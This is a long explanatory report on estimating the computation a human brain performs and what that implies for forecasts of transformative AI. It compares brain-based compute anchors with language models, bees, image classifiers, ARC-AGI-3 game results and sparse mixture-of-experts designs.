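Carlsmith distinguishes the computation needed to predict a system from the usefulness of what the system does. For example, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but nobody could use the hurricane to do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues measured the computation needed to predict a neuron's behavior. Their measurement doesn't show whether the neuron does anything that would otherwise need a seven-layer network.

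Counting the operations of a device's parts can greatly overstate the computation it performs. A V100 chip has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, so that estimate would be about 200,000 times too high. Byrnes makes the same point with the example of a simulated pocket calculator.

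Predicting the retina's spikes may take more computation than doing the retina's work. Moravec's method takes about 1,000 operations a second per output cell to detect edges and motion, while the networks that predict the cell's spikes take 1e7 to 1e8. Some of the difference comes from functions that Moravec left out, such as adapting to changes in light. But Carlsmith would be surprised if those functions accounted for a factor of 10,000 or more.

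Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs, can make a neuron more capable with little extra computation. Suppose a simple neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at 1 FLOP each and then applies a firing threshold, which takes another 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. Now suppose that ten branches each add up 100 of the inputs and apply their own threshold before the cell body combines the results. This neuron can respond to more complicated patterns but needs only 1,120 FLOP.

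Because dendrites form a tree, the number of branches with their own threshold can't exceed the number of inputs. In this example, the branches could therefore increase the computation at most about elevenfold. The argument is weaker if a program skips silent synapses, because recalculating hundreds of thresholds every millisecond could then take 100 to 1,000 times more computation than handling the occasional spike.

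Experiments on dendrites also suggest that a modest network could do much of what a neuron does. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes how Poirazi and Mel predicted a pyramidal neuron's output in 2003 using a two-layer network whose first layer represented the neuron's branches. Later experiments found that some dendrites can signal when either of two inputs is active but not when both are. Three connected artificial units can compute this function, which is beyond a single unit.

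Earlier studies of this kind predicted a neuron's average firing rate, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues predicted individual spikes to the millisecond. If the brain uses mostly average rates, much of the detail that the seven-layer network reproduces doesn't affect behaviour. If exact timing matters, more of the network's complexity may be necessary. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many parts of the brain, but not all. Neurons in an owl's hearing system, for example, respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds.

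A network trained to do a task can also match neurons without being trained to imitate them. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* tested speech recognition networks on recordings from squirrel monkeys. At most recording sites, the networks' learned features predicted the neurons' spikes better than the sound's frequencies did, even in time windows as short as 20 milliseconds. This supports comparing brain regions with artificial systems, although recognising the same features doesn't prove that the network does everything the brain region does.

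Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test: training a living neuron on a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. If one neuron could do it, the case for very high estimates would be much stronger. Christiano was very sceptical that it could. Without such a result, 2e21 is best read as the compute needed to copy neurons with current methods, rather than the compute their work requires.

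### The running cost of a language model

A language model with 1e11 parameters that uses all of them for every token needs 2e11 FLOP per token, at 2 FLOP per parameter. At a human reading speed of 4 tokens a second, the model uses about 8e11 FLOP per subjective second.

| Estimate | FLOP per subjective second | Multiple of the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's low end for the brain | 1e13 | 12 |
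| Carlsmith's best guess for the brain | 1e15 | 1,250 |
| Cotra's transformative model, ten times her central figure for the brain | 1e16 | 12,500 |
| Carlsmith's high end for the brain | 1e17 | 125,000 |

The language model is about four orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate.

The figure of 2 FLOP per parameter leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with the earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. A model of this size might have 100 layers, each about 9,000 units wide. With 100,000 earlier tokens to compare, a standard design would use about 3.6e11 FLOP per token on attention, which nearly triples the total but closes only a small part of the gap.

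### Reasoning tokens and parallel agents

A subjective second is easy to define for a model that reads a text once at human speed. It is harder to define for a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of working, often hidden from the user, before it answers.

Suppose the model above writes 20,000 hidden tokens and then a 500-token answer to solve a difficult mathematics problem that would take a skilled person 12 minutes. The token counts are assumptions, since token use varies widely with the problem and the effort setting. The model performs 4.1e15 FLOP (20,500 × 2e11), but its running cost depends on how many subjective seconds have passed.

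| How subjective time is counted | Subjective time | FLOP per subjective second |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, at 4 a second | 85 minutes | 8e11 |
| Time a person would need | 12 minutes | 5.7e12 |
| Tokens in the answer only, at 4 a second | 2 minutes | 3.3e13 |

The results differ by a factor of 41, although the model does the same work in each case. Counting every token treats the hidden working as thought, which implies that the model thinks slowly, whereas counting only the answer treats the working as part of producing each word.

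The time a person would need is the most useful measure for comparing the model with a remote worker, because Cotra's virtual human has to work as quickly as a person. By that measure, the model still uses about 175 times less computation than Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. A brain performing 1e15 FLOP/s for 12 minutes does 7.2e17 FLOP, and the model would have to write 3.6 million tokens to use that much computation.

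Teams of agents raise a similar difficulty. If 100 copies of the model work at once, each at 4 tokens a second, they perform 8e13 FLOP/s together. That total is the running cost if the team counts as one thinker, but if the copies count separately, each still uses 8e11 FLOP/s and the team gets through 100 subjective seconds every second.

On real hardware, each copy can generate about 50 tokens a second, so it performs 1e13 FLOP/s. A hundred copies match Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, and a thousand match Cotra's 1e16. The copies all have the same 1e11 parameters, so adding more increases total computation but not stored knowledge. They also have to exchange results as text, and some problems can't be divided among them because each step depends on the one before.

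These choices do not change the compute needed to train on a given amount of text. If a forecaster decides that a subjective second contains 164 tokens instead of 4, the compute needed to run the model for a subjective second rises 41-fold, but the same text lasts 1/41 as many subjective seconds.

The number of parameters, however, depends on how many tokens the model processes per subjective second. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model that processes 4 tokens per subjective second has 1.25e15 parameters. One that processes 164 has about 3e13, a tenth of Cotra's median, and uses 328 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, within the 1,000 she allowed for. A model with 1e11 parameters would have to process 50,000 tokens per subjective second to reach 1e16 FLOP, far beyond the range she considered.

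## Comparisons between models and animal brains

The neural network anchors assume that a model and a brain with similar amounts of computation have roughly similar abilities. Nobody could test this at human size in 2020, but some animals' brains were about the size of the models of the time. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses, and a mouse has about a trillion synapses. If a model the size of a bee's brain is about as capable as a bee, that is some evidence that a model slightly larger than a human brain could do a person's work.

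### Models the size of a bee or a mouse

At Cotra's rate of about one FLOP per synapse per second, a bee's brain performs 1e9 FLOP/s and a mouse's 1e12. She expected the models of 2020 to fall between the two animals in ability. The StarCraft program AlphaStar used about as much computation as a bee's brain, and she thought it was about as impressive as a bee. GPT-3 uses about 1.4e12 FLOP per subjective second at human reading speed, slightly more than a mouse's brain.

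Any ranking of AlphaStar against a bee is subjective, because there is no test that both can take. Scott Alexander asked of the comparison in Astral Codex Ten, "Impressive at what? Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?"

However, Cotra needed only a very rough ranking. She reasoned that if a transformative model took ten orders of magnitude more training compute than she estimated, the models of 2020 should have been nowhere near as capable as a fruit fly. If it took ten orders of magnitude less, they should have been as capable as primates or large birds. Training compute varies roughly with the square of model size, so either error would put the size off by a factor of about 100,000, which is roughly the difference between a bee and the worm *C. elegans*, or between a bee and a person. An informal comparison can probably rule out an error that large, but it can't settle whether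 Cotra or Byrnes is right, because his upper bound of 1e14 FLOP/s is only a hundred times lower than her estimate.

Synapse counts for animals are themselves uncertain. *GPT-175bee*, a humorous post, proposes the bee as a unit of model size, equal to a billion parameters. GPT-3 is then 175 bees, or about one hedgehog, and PaLM is 540 bees, or about one chinchilla. The chinchilla's count is a guess based on rabbits, which have around 500 billion synapses. That is half of Cotra's figure for the mouse, which has a much smaller brain. The two sources evidently use different counting methods, so a claim that a model is mouse-sized could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

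Based on what models could already do, one reader of the post concluded that a parameter was equivalent to 10 to 100 synapses, at least in models trained for a very long time. Another replied that GPT-3 performed its own task at or above human level, but that human brains also do other things.

### A bee in a maze and an image classifier

Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy who posted as guicost in 2021, looked for a task that both bees and models had attempted. The best match was few-shot image classification, in which a learner sees only a few examples of each category and then classifies new pictures. Shor chose it partly because a model that learns new tasks quickly could have a transformative effect. Many other skills would make a poor comparison. Arithmetic, for example, doesn't help in estimating the size of a transformative model, because a computer adds two numbers with a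 single FLOP, while a human brain performs a few quadrillion in the time it takes to do the same sum.

The figures for bees come from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee flew into a maze, saw a sample picture, and flew on to a chamber from which it could see four more pictures: a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. A tube beside the matching picture led to sugar solution. Each bee made about 80 rewarded visits over three days, learning to find the picture identical to the sample. The researchers then replaced the four pictures with new ones, so that the correct picture was in the same category as the sample but not identical to it. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

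The bees had done no better at finding identical pictures, so Shor suspected that poor eyesight was limiting their performance. From where the bees made their choice, each picture had an effective resolution of only about 20 by 20 pixels.

Shor compared the bees with a 2019 classifier that was given one example from each of five categories, in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. It was right 72.8% of the time. Shor estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five categories instead of four. Other models scored up to about 90%, but this one's score was closest to the bees'.

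Shor then estimated the computation that each used:

- **The model:** a similar network with 18 layers takes 5e8 FLOP for a larger picture. Scaling down to 12 layers and the smaller picture gives about 2e7 FLOP.
- **The bee's synapses:** 1e9 synapses, each carrying 0.3 signals a second at 10 FLOP per signal, take 3e9 FLOP/s.
- **The bee's neurons:** working out when each of 1e6 neurons fires, at 1e4 FLOP/s per neuron, takes 1e10 FLOP/s.
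- **One choice by the bee:** the mushroom bodies, which handle much of a bee's vision and learning, contain a third of its neurons. A third of the total is about 4e9 FLOP/s, and at five seconds per choice this comes to 2e10 FLOP.

The bee therefore used about a thousand times as much computation as the model to do slightly worse.

That ratio could easily be ten or a hundred times too high. Zhang and colleagues did not report how long a choice took, and Shor picked five seconds "somewhat arbitrarily". If a bee needs half a second to recognise a picture, the ratio falls to 100. Most of the bee's computation comes from deciding when neurons fire, which Cotra's simpler count leaves out. At her rate of one FLOP per synapse per second, the same choice takes about 1.7e9 FLOP, or 80 times as much as the model. The mushroom bodies also do more than classify pictures. Carlsmith assumed that people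 use 0.3% to 10% of the visual cortex to recognise images. If the same share applies to the mushroom bodies, Shor's ratio of 1,000 falls to between 3 and 100. Two of these corrections together could remove most of the difference.

### How far the bees should move the estimate

Carlsmith's range for the brain implies that a transformative model a thousand times more efficient than a human brain would need 1e10 to 1e14 FLOP per subjective second. Putting this into Cotra's forecast moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor advised moving it only to 2045 because the result was so uncertain.

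Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the comparison favoured the model because developers had trained it for one task, while the bee evolved to do many. A bee also uses its eyes to judge distance and detect movement, and it can probably recognise more varied images. It may sometimes know the right answer but fly elsewhere anyway. Shah thought a transformative model would also be narrower than a person but would still need a broad understanding of the world, so its advantage over the brain should be much smaller than the classifier's advantage over the bee. He guessed that the ratio should be about 50 times lower.

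| View | Model compared with the brain | FLOP per subjective second, with the brain at 1e15 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 10 times more computation | 1e16 |
| Shah, after the bee study | 20 times less | 5e13 |
| The bee ratio taken literally | 1,000 times less | 1e12 |

Shah's figure is 200 times lower than Cotra's, which would reduce training compute by a factor of about 40,000. The bee ratio, taken literally, would reduce it by a factor of about 100 million.

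Shor also saw the result as some support for using brains as anchors, since a factor of 1,000 is not much larger than the uncertainty about the brain's computation. This standard is generous, because a method that can be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction can't distinguish between most of the rival estimates of model size. The study is stronger evidence about whether brains or models use computation better. Shor had expected bees to use it better than models and found the reverse, which counts against Cotra's tenfold penalty for human designs.

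Bees needed orders of magnitude fewer practice tasks than the model, and they could match categories after learning only to match identical pictures. They may have evolved useful background knowledge, which researchers can't control for as they can for a model's training data.

### An image model and the visual cortex

*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* matches CoAtNet-7, an image classifier with 2.5 billion parameters, with V1, the first area of the human cortex to process what the eyes see. V1 has about 280 million neurons, or 0.3% of the brain's 86 billion.

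CoAtNet-7 takes 2.6e12 FLOP to classify a picture, or 2.6e13 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. Scaling up by the number of neurons (86 billion ÷ 280 million, or about 307) gives 8e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Training the classifier took 2e23 FLOP, which the same scaling raises to 6e25 FLOP for a brain, far below Cotra's estimates for the neural network anchors. Spread over 18 years of life, that is about 1e17 FLOP/s (the post gives 5e16, apparently through an arithmetic error).

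The author came to distrust the estimate after collecting most of the data. The method works only if the model does everything the brain region does, and V1 does much more than classify still images. CoAtNet-7 takes images of 512 by 512 pixels, or about a quarter of a million pixels, while the eye has 120 million rods, the cells that detect dim light. The visual system also has to combine the blurred fragments it receives as the eyes dart about, and track movement. The author looked for a closer match in hearing, but speech recognition could not yet pick out one voice at a noisy party as people can.

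Those omissions make the estimate too low, but comparing CoAtNet-7 with V1 alone makes it too high. People also need later areas of the visual cortex to recognise an object, so CoAtNet-7 does part of the work of a larger region. Comparing it with more neurons would reduce the factor of 307. Kate Storrs, a vision scientist, thought it was hard to say how much of the visual system's task such a network captures, according to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020).

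The choice of model matters even more. Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex used a classifier that takes 1e9 FLOP per picture, about 1/2,600 as much as CoAtNet-7. With that classifier, the calculation for V1 would give 3e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Developers often use much more computation for a small gain in accuracy, so the estimate partly depends on how accurate the forecaster thinks a model must be to match a person. Cannell's comparisons of brain regions with models have the same problem.

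### Cotra's video-game prediction

Cotra also used animals to estimate how large a model must be to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. As of 2020, no model had learned, during use, a skill that would take a person more than a few minutes to learn. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, but Cotra noted that these were mostly tasks a person could do in under a minute from the description alone. She suggested that this was because the models had been too small, the training episodes too short, or both.

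She had seen good evidence that mice learn complex behaviour, and more ambiguous evidence for smaller animals, so she chose a model size between a bee and a mouse, with at least 3e9 parameters. Evolution selected mice for survival in the wild, so she expected a mouse-sized model trained specifically to learn new tasks to be much better at learning them than a mouse.

People take a few hours to learn a new game well, and she set the effective horizon length at one hour. The rest follows from her scaling law:

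- 3e9 to the power 0.8 is about 3.8e7, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5e10 data points.
- At 3,600 seconds each, training takes 2.3e14 subjective seconds, or about 7 million years of play.
- At 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, this comes to 2.3e25 FLOP.

This matches her stated answer, despite a mistake in her printed formula. She was not surprised that nobody had done it, because it would have cost $200 million.

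### Unfamiliar games in 2025 and 2026

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing this prediction. It is a set of small video games from ARC Prize, a foundation that runs benchmarks devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorise them. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. At each step, the player gets a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, with no explanation of the goal. To score 100%, a model must finish every level in no more actions than the human baseline, which comes from people playing the game for the first time.

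The score measures how much experience a model needs, which is what Cotra meant by learning quickly. It doesn't measure how much the model computes between moves. The baseline was originally the second-best person's number of actions. ARC Prize explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that it changed this because, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could decide a player's score.

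Models can now learn games like those in ARC-AGI-3 from as little experience as people need. When ARC Prize released three preview games in July 2025, it stressed the gap between people and AI, and at the full launch in March 2026 the best verified score was only 0.51%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.78% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra generally needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it finished. By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%.

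This fits Cotra's claim that a model well short of brain size could do it, but the timing doesn't fit her account of what had held models back. If the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year from PaLM's level in 2022, they passed her figure of 2e25 FLOP around the end of 2023 and had reached about 4e26 FLOP when the best score was 0.51%. Her figure was for a model trained specifically to learn games, so these general models may have needed more compute. The test may also have understated their ability.

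There is good evidence that a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends partly on its harness, the program that passes it each new screen and carries out its moves. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed older material to save space. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues used a harness that has the model write the game's rules as a program, check them against what has happened so far and use them to plan its moves. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without any change to its parameters. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

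A low score in early 2026 was therefore poor evidence that models were too small. Size may still matter, because models that developers offer as small or fast do far worse on the games than the leading models. The official scores in ARC Prize's *Results* show this most clearly when compared with scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static puzzles.

| Model, autumn 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
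|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Inkling 2 Small is 12 percentage points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the still puzzles and 95 points behind on the games. Cotra would expect such a steep drop if learning to learn requires a certain model size. But smaller models usually get less training as well, and a better harness might raise their scores as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs scored 72.56% in a separate competition with an open-source program that runs offline, so it didn't need a company's largest model.

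One hour may also be too long a horizon length for these games. *Humans Achieve 100% While Top AI Models Score Below 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3* (Lao Guo's Learning Space) reports a median time of 7.4 minutes for the 486 people who played them. With that horizon length, Cotra's formula gives about 3e24 FLOP, close to PaLM's training compute.

The results don't test her minimum of 3e9 parameters, because even GPT-3 was 58 times that size. A model with 1e9 parameters that learned new games as quickly as a person would show that the minimum was too high. If models of that size all failed where larger ones succeeded, even after long training on thousands of games and with a good harness, her argument from mice and bees would look much stronger.

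### One skill and a whole animal

A specialised model usually looks more efficient than an animal because the comparison counts the animal's whole brain, which also supports abilities the model doesn't have. This effect is larger for narrower skills. A computer is about a quadrillion times more efficient than a person at arithmetic. A model is perhaps a thousand times more efficient than a bee at classifying pictures, and much less than that after accounting for the bee's other uses of its brain.

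Forecasters can try to correct for this by counting only the part of the brain that does the task, as Shor did with the mushroom bodies. But the same neurons may help a bee recognise a flower, remember where it was and steer towards it, so each task may have no definite share of the brain.

A fairer test would give the model more to do. One of Shor's readers suggested asking how much of a bee's behaviour developers could reproduce by combining several models, for example in a drone. If the drone could find flowers in an unfamiliar field, return to its base and learn which flowers were worth visiting, researchers could compare its total computation with the bee's 1e9 to 1e10 FLOP/s, but developers have little commercial reason to build such a drone.

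Even a perfect artificial bee would not show how much of a person's ability a transformative model needs. Remote work involves learning new tasks, planning and understanding other people, and researchers cannot infer how much computation those take from a picture classifier or a bee.

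## Sparse activity in brains and mixture-of-experts models

Most synapses in a brain carry no signal at any given moment, whereas an ordinary artificial network uses every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models leave most of their parameters idle, which makes them more like brains. Cotra's conversion of computation into parameters does not fit these models, because her ratio of 30 FLOP per parameter per second comes from networks that use all their parameters.

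### The energy cost of a spike

When a neuron fires, ions flow across its membrane and those of the neurons it signals to, and the cells must then pump the ions back. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated that one spike in the human cortex uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, which supplies the cell's energy. About half of this is used for the currents the spike sets off in other neurons, and a third for carrying the spike along the output fibre.

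From this cost he worked out how many spikes the cortex can afford:

- The cortex uses 3.4e21 ATP molecules a minute, and about half of that goes on pumping ions.
- Most of the pumping keeps cells at their resting voltage. That leaves 3.9e20 molecules a minute for spikes, or 6.5e18 a second.
- Each spike needs 2.2e9 molecules for pumping, so the cortex can afford about 3e9 spikes a second.
- Shared among 1.9e10 cortical neurons, this comes to 0.16 spikes a second each.

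A few neurons can fire much faster if the rest stay quiet. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, the cortex can sustain strong signals in only 1 in 312 neurons at a time. Lennie estimated that even when the visual cortex is heavily engaged, only between 1 in 25 and 1 in 63 of its neurons are active at once.

He had adapted his method from a rodent study, Attwell and Laughlin's *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), which concluded that up to 15% of neurons could be active together. Humans can sustain less activity because a human spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's, while human cortex burns glucose a third as fast.

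Both budgets overstated the energy a spike uses because they relied on measurements from the squid's giant nerve fibre, which takes in four times the minimum sodium a spike requires. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, used newer measurements showing that cortical neurons in mammals take in only 24% more than the minimum. This cut the spikes' estimated share of signalling energy in rat cortex from 47% to 21%. *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* calculates that a similar reduction would let rat neurons average 6.8 spikes a second instead of 4. Applying the correction to Lennie's figures raises his human average only from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes a second, because synapses account for a larger share of the energy a human spike uses.

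Recordings from living brains suggest higher firing rates than the energy calculations do. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites averages of 1.5 to 4 spikes a second. But electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith mentions an estimate that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. He therefore gives the energy calculations more weight than the recordings.

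### Fewer signals through the same synapses

Lennie's figures for cell and synapse density imply about 17,500 synapses per neuron and 3.3e14 in the whole cortex. Multiplying the number of synapses by a firing rate gives the number of signals that reach them each second, including signals that don't trigger the release of any transmitter.

| Average spikes per neuron per second | Basis | Cortical synapses | Signals per second |
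|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Lennie's best estimate | 3.3e14 | 5e13 |
| 0.94 | Lennie's most generous assumptions | 3.3e14 | 3e14 |
| 4 | Attwell and Laughlin's figure for rats | 3.3e14 | 1.3e15 |
| 50 | Every neuron strongly active | 3.3e14 | 1.7e16 |

If each signal counts as one FLOP, the last column is also an estimate of the cortex's computation. This estimate varies by a factor of about 300, while the number of synapses stays the same. A synapse still stores learned information even when it carries no signal for a minute.

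Cotra's estimate of the brain's computation already reflects sparse firing, since she assumed about one spike per synapse per second. But she did not adjust for sparse activity when she converted the model's computation into a parameter count. She divided by 30, a ratio typical of networks without idle parameters.

### How a mixture-of-experts model works

Most language models alternate between attention layers, which compare each token with earlier ones, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some or all of the feed-forward layers with a set of parallel networks, called experts, and a small network, called a router, that chooses among them.

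Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *GShard*, built a translation model with experts in every other feed-forward layer. When a token reaches one of these layers, the following happens:

1. The router gives every expert a score for that token.
2. The layer sends the token to the two experts with the highest scores, or sometimes only to the best one.
3. Each chosen expert calculates an output, while the others do nothing.
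4. The layer averages the outputs, giving more weight to the expert with the higher score.

If the top two scores are 0.6 and 0.2, for example, the first expert's output gets a weight of 0.75 and the second's gets 0.25. The next token may go to a different pair of experts, and each token may go to a different pair in a later layer.

The router and the experts learn together, without developers assigning a subject to each expert. This can go wrong if the router sends most tokens to a few experts and the rest get hardly any training. Lepikhin and colleagues limited how many tokens each expert could take from a batch and added a training penalty for uneven use. If both experts chosen for a token had reached this limit, the token skipped the layer.

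A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a single token. Suppose a model has 1e9 parameters that every token passes through and 64 experts with 5e8 parameters each, counted across all layers. If each token uses two experts, the model has 3.3e10 total parameters but only 2e9 active ones. It needs about 4e9 FLOP per token, compared with 6.6e10 for an ordinary (dense) model of the same total size.

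In GShard, increasing a model's total parameters from 37.5 billion to 600 billion improved its translations and took only 3.6 times as much training compute. The largest version took 22 core-years to train on Google's chips. The best dense model in the comparison had 2.3 billion parameters, took 235 core-years and translated less well.

### Similarities to the brain and differences from it

Activity in a mixture-of-experts model can be close to as sparse as activity in the brain. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active for each token. Each token goes to 8 of the model's 384 experts, as well as to the parts of the network that every token uses. At a human reading speed of four tokens a second, a dense model uses each parameter four times a second, while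 an average Kimi K2 expert handles one token every 12 seconds. At Lennie's firing rate, a synapse receives a spike about every six seconds.

The selection works very differently, however. A router determines in advance which experts to skip, and each expert is a block of millions of parameters or more. The brain has no known counterpart to the router. Each neuron fires or stays silent depending on the signals it receives, so activity can vary cell by cell. A chip would save little by skipping individual neurons this way, because it works efficiently only on large blocks of numbers.

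The amount of activity also varies more in a brain than in a mixture-of-experts model. Kimi K2 uses eight experts for every token, easy or hard, whereas the human visual cortex uses about 50% more glucose when a person looks at a rich, flickering scene than in darkness. Total energy use hardly changes with mental effort, so Lennie concluded that the brain must shift energy between regions as tasks demand.

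An idle expert performs no operations but still takes up memory, and an idle neuron still uses energy to maintain its resting voltage. Lennie estimates that maintaining resting voltages takes 28% of the cortex's energy, about twice as much as spikes do. Brains and mixture-of-experts models both store much more than they use at once. Using only a small part at a time saves energy in a brain and computation in a model, so the best proportion for a brain may not be the best for a model.

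### One running cost, three parameter counts

A model with 1e12 total and 3.2e10 active parameters, close to Kimi K2's size, performs 6.4e10 FLOP per token. At four tokens per subjective second, that is 2.6e11 FLOP per subjective second, or 0.26 FLOP per stored parameter.

| Type of model | FLOP per stored parameter per second | Parameters at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, 3.2% active | 0.26 | 4e16 |
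| Dense language model | 8 | 1e15 |
| Cotra's neural network anchors | 30 | 3e14 |

All three models take the same computation to run, but the first stores about 130 times as many parameters as the third. The first model has 40 to 400 times as many parameters as the brain has synapses, so the close match between Cotra's median and the synapse count disappears.

Cotra treated GShard, a mixture-of-experts model, as an exception to her typical range of 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass. The model in the table performs only 0.064. Its ratio of FLOP per second to parameters is near the bottom of her wider range of 0.1 to 1,000. She thought higher ratios more likely because a model with fewer parameters needs less training data.

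That reasoning assumes data is the main expense. If developers want to save computation instead, how far they should lower the ratio depends on how much the idle parameters improve the model.

### What idle parameters add

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) made an early large study of this question in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. They compared three ways of choosing experts, in models whose sizes spanned five orders of magnitude. More parameters and more computation per token each improved performance independently. The researchers combined the two into an "effective parameter count", which puts sparse and dense models on a common scale.

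In early experiments, experts helped less as the rest of the model grew, which would limit their benefit in a brain-sized model. Later researchers attributed this partly to training models of every size on the same amount of text. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that experts help less as active parameters increase if the amount of text is fixed, but help more as the amount of text increases if the model's size is fixed. Developers normally increase both, so the early result doesn't show that sparse designs stop being useful at large sizes.

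Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, varied sparsity more systematically. They trained language models with 0% to 98% of their experts idle, using budgets of 3e19 to 1e21 FLOP. For a given budget, the best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, so they trained on more text. They also predicted text better.

If memory limits a model's total size, one level of sparsity works best. Below about 500 million parameters, dense models did best at most budgets, because a small model with most of its experts inactive has too few active parameters to perform well.

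Abnar and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the model's prediction error:

error = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β + c ÷ (1 − S)^λ + d ÷ ((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and S is the share of experts that are idle. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. A budget of 6e20 FLOP can train a dense model with 2e9 parameters on 5e10 tokens, which is close to the best dense choice. The formula gives this model an error of 2.34. The same budget can train a sparse model with 1e10 total and 1e9 active parameters on 1e11 tokens. The formula gives the sparse model a lower error, about 2.15, even though it uses half as much computation per token.

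Kimi K2's developers kept the active parameters fixed and increased the number of experts, and the survey reports that performance kept improving. Unlike Abnar and colleagues' comparison, this one holds the computation per token constant, so it gives more direct evidence that idle parameters are useful in themselves.

The most detailed study of 2026 also supports this. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), working at Amazon, fitted a scaling law to models with up to 79 billion total and 2.7 billion active parameters. They also trained models with up to 250 billion total parameters to check the designs their method selected. According to their scaling law, the error for a fixed number of FLOP kept falling as sparsity rose to about 98%, the highest level in the data.

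The limit came from the hardware. Sparse models spend more time moving data between chips, and their small experts leave each chip partly idle. On 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful FLOP as the densest. With 32 chips and five days, the best sparsity was below the maximum, because a sparser model could not process enough text in time. The best ratio of computation to parameters therefore depends partly on the chips and cables available in a given year, which makes it a poor constant for a long-range forecast.

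### Knowledge and reasoning

Prediction error may not be the right measure of a transformative model. Abnar and colleagues found that sparse and dense models with the same prediction error mostly did equally well on tests of knowledge and language, but the sparse models did worse on reading comprehension. They suggested that reading comprehension questions need more computation per token, and cited an earlier study in which experts improved memory more than reasoning.

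A model can make up some of the difference by writing out its reasoning. Abnar and colleagues gave school mathematics problems to one sparse model and several dense models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using examples of different lengths to prompt longer or shorter answers. Longer answers helped every model. The 14-billion-parameter model rose from 20% to 70% correct, while the smallest rose only from 1% to 5%. The sparse model gained more per extra word than its active parameters alone would predict. Only one sparse model was tested, but the result suggests that idle parameters help with reasoning if the model writes enough to make use of them.

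The experiments suggest that stored knowledge and computation per token both matter, in proportions that vary with the task. A forecaster could compare total parameters with synapses if only stored knowledge mattered, but active parameters are the better measure of size if reasoning depends mainly on computation per token.

### Which count determines the training data

Cotra's formula uses the parameter count only to estimate the amount of training data, which grows as that count to the power 0.8. Replacing 3e14 with the sparse model's 4e16 total parameters raises training compute about 50-fold. Using its roughly 1.25e15 active parameters instead raises training compute threefold.

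There are reasonable arguments for using either the total or the active parameter count. A network has to learn all its parameters, and each expert in Kimi K2 processes only about one token in 48, so the total suggests how much there is to learn. But training compute depends on the active parameters, and developers decide how much text to train on by weighing the compute it requires against the compute a larger model would require.

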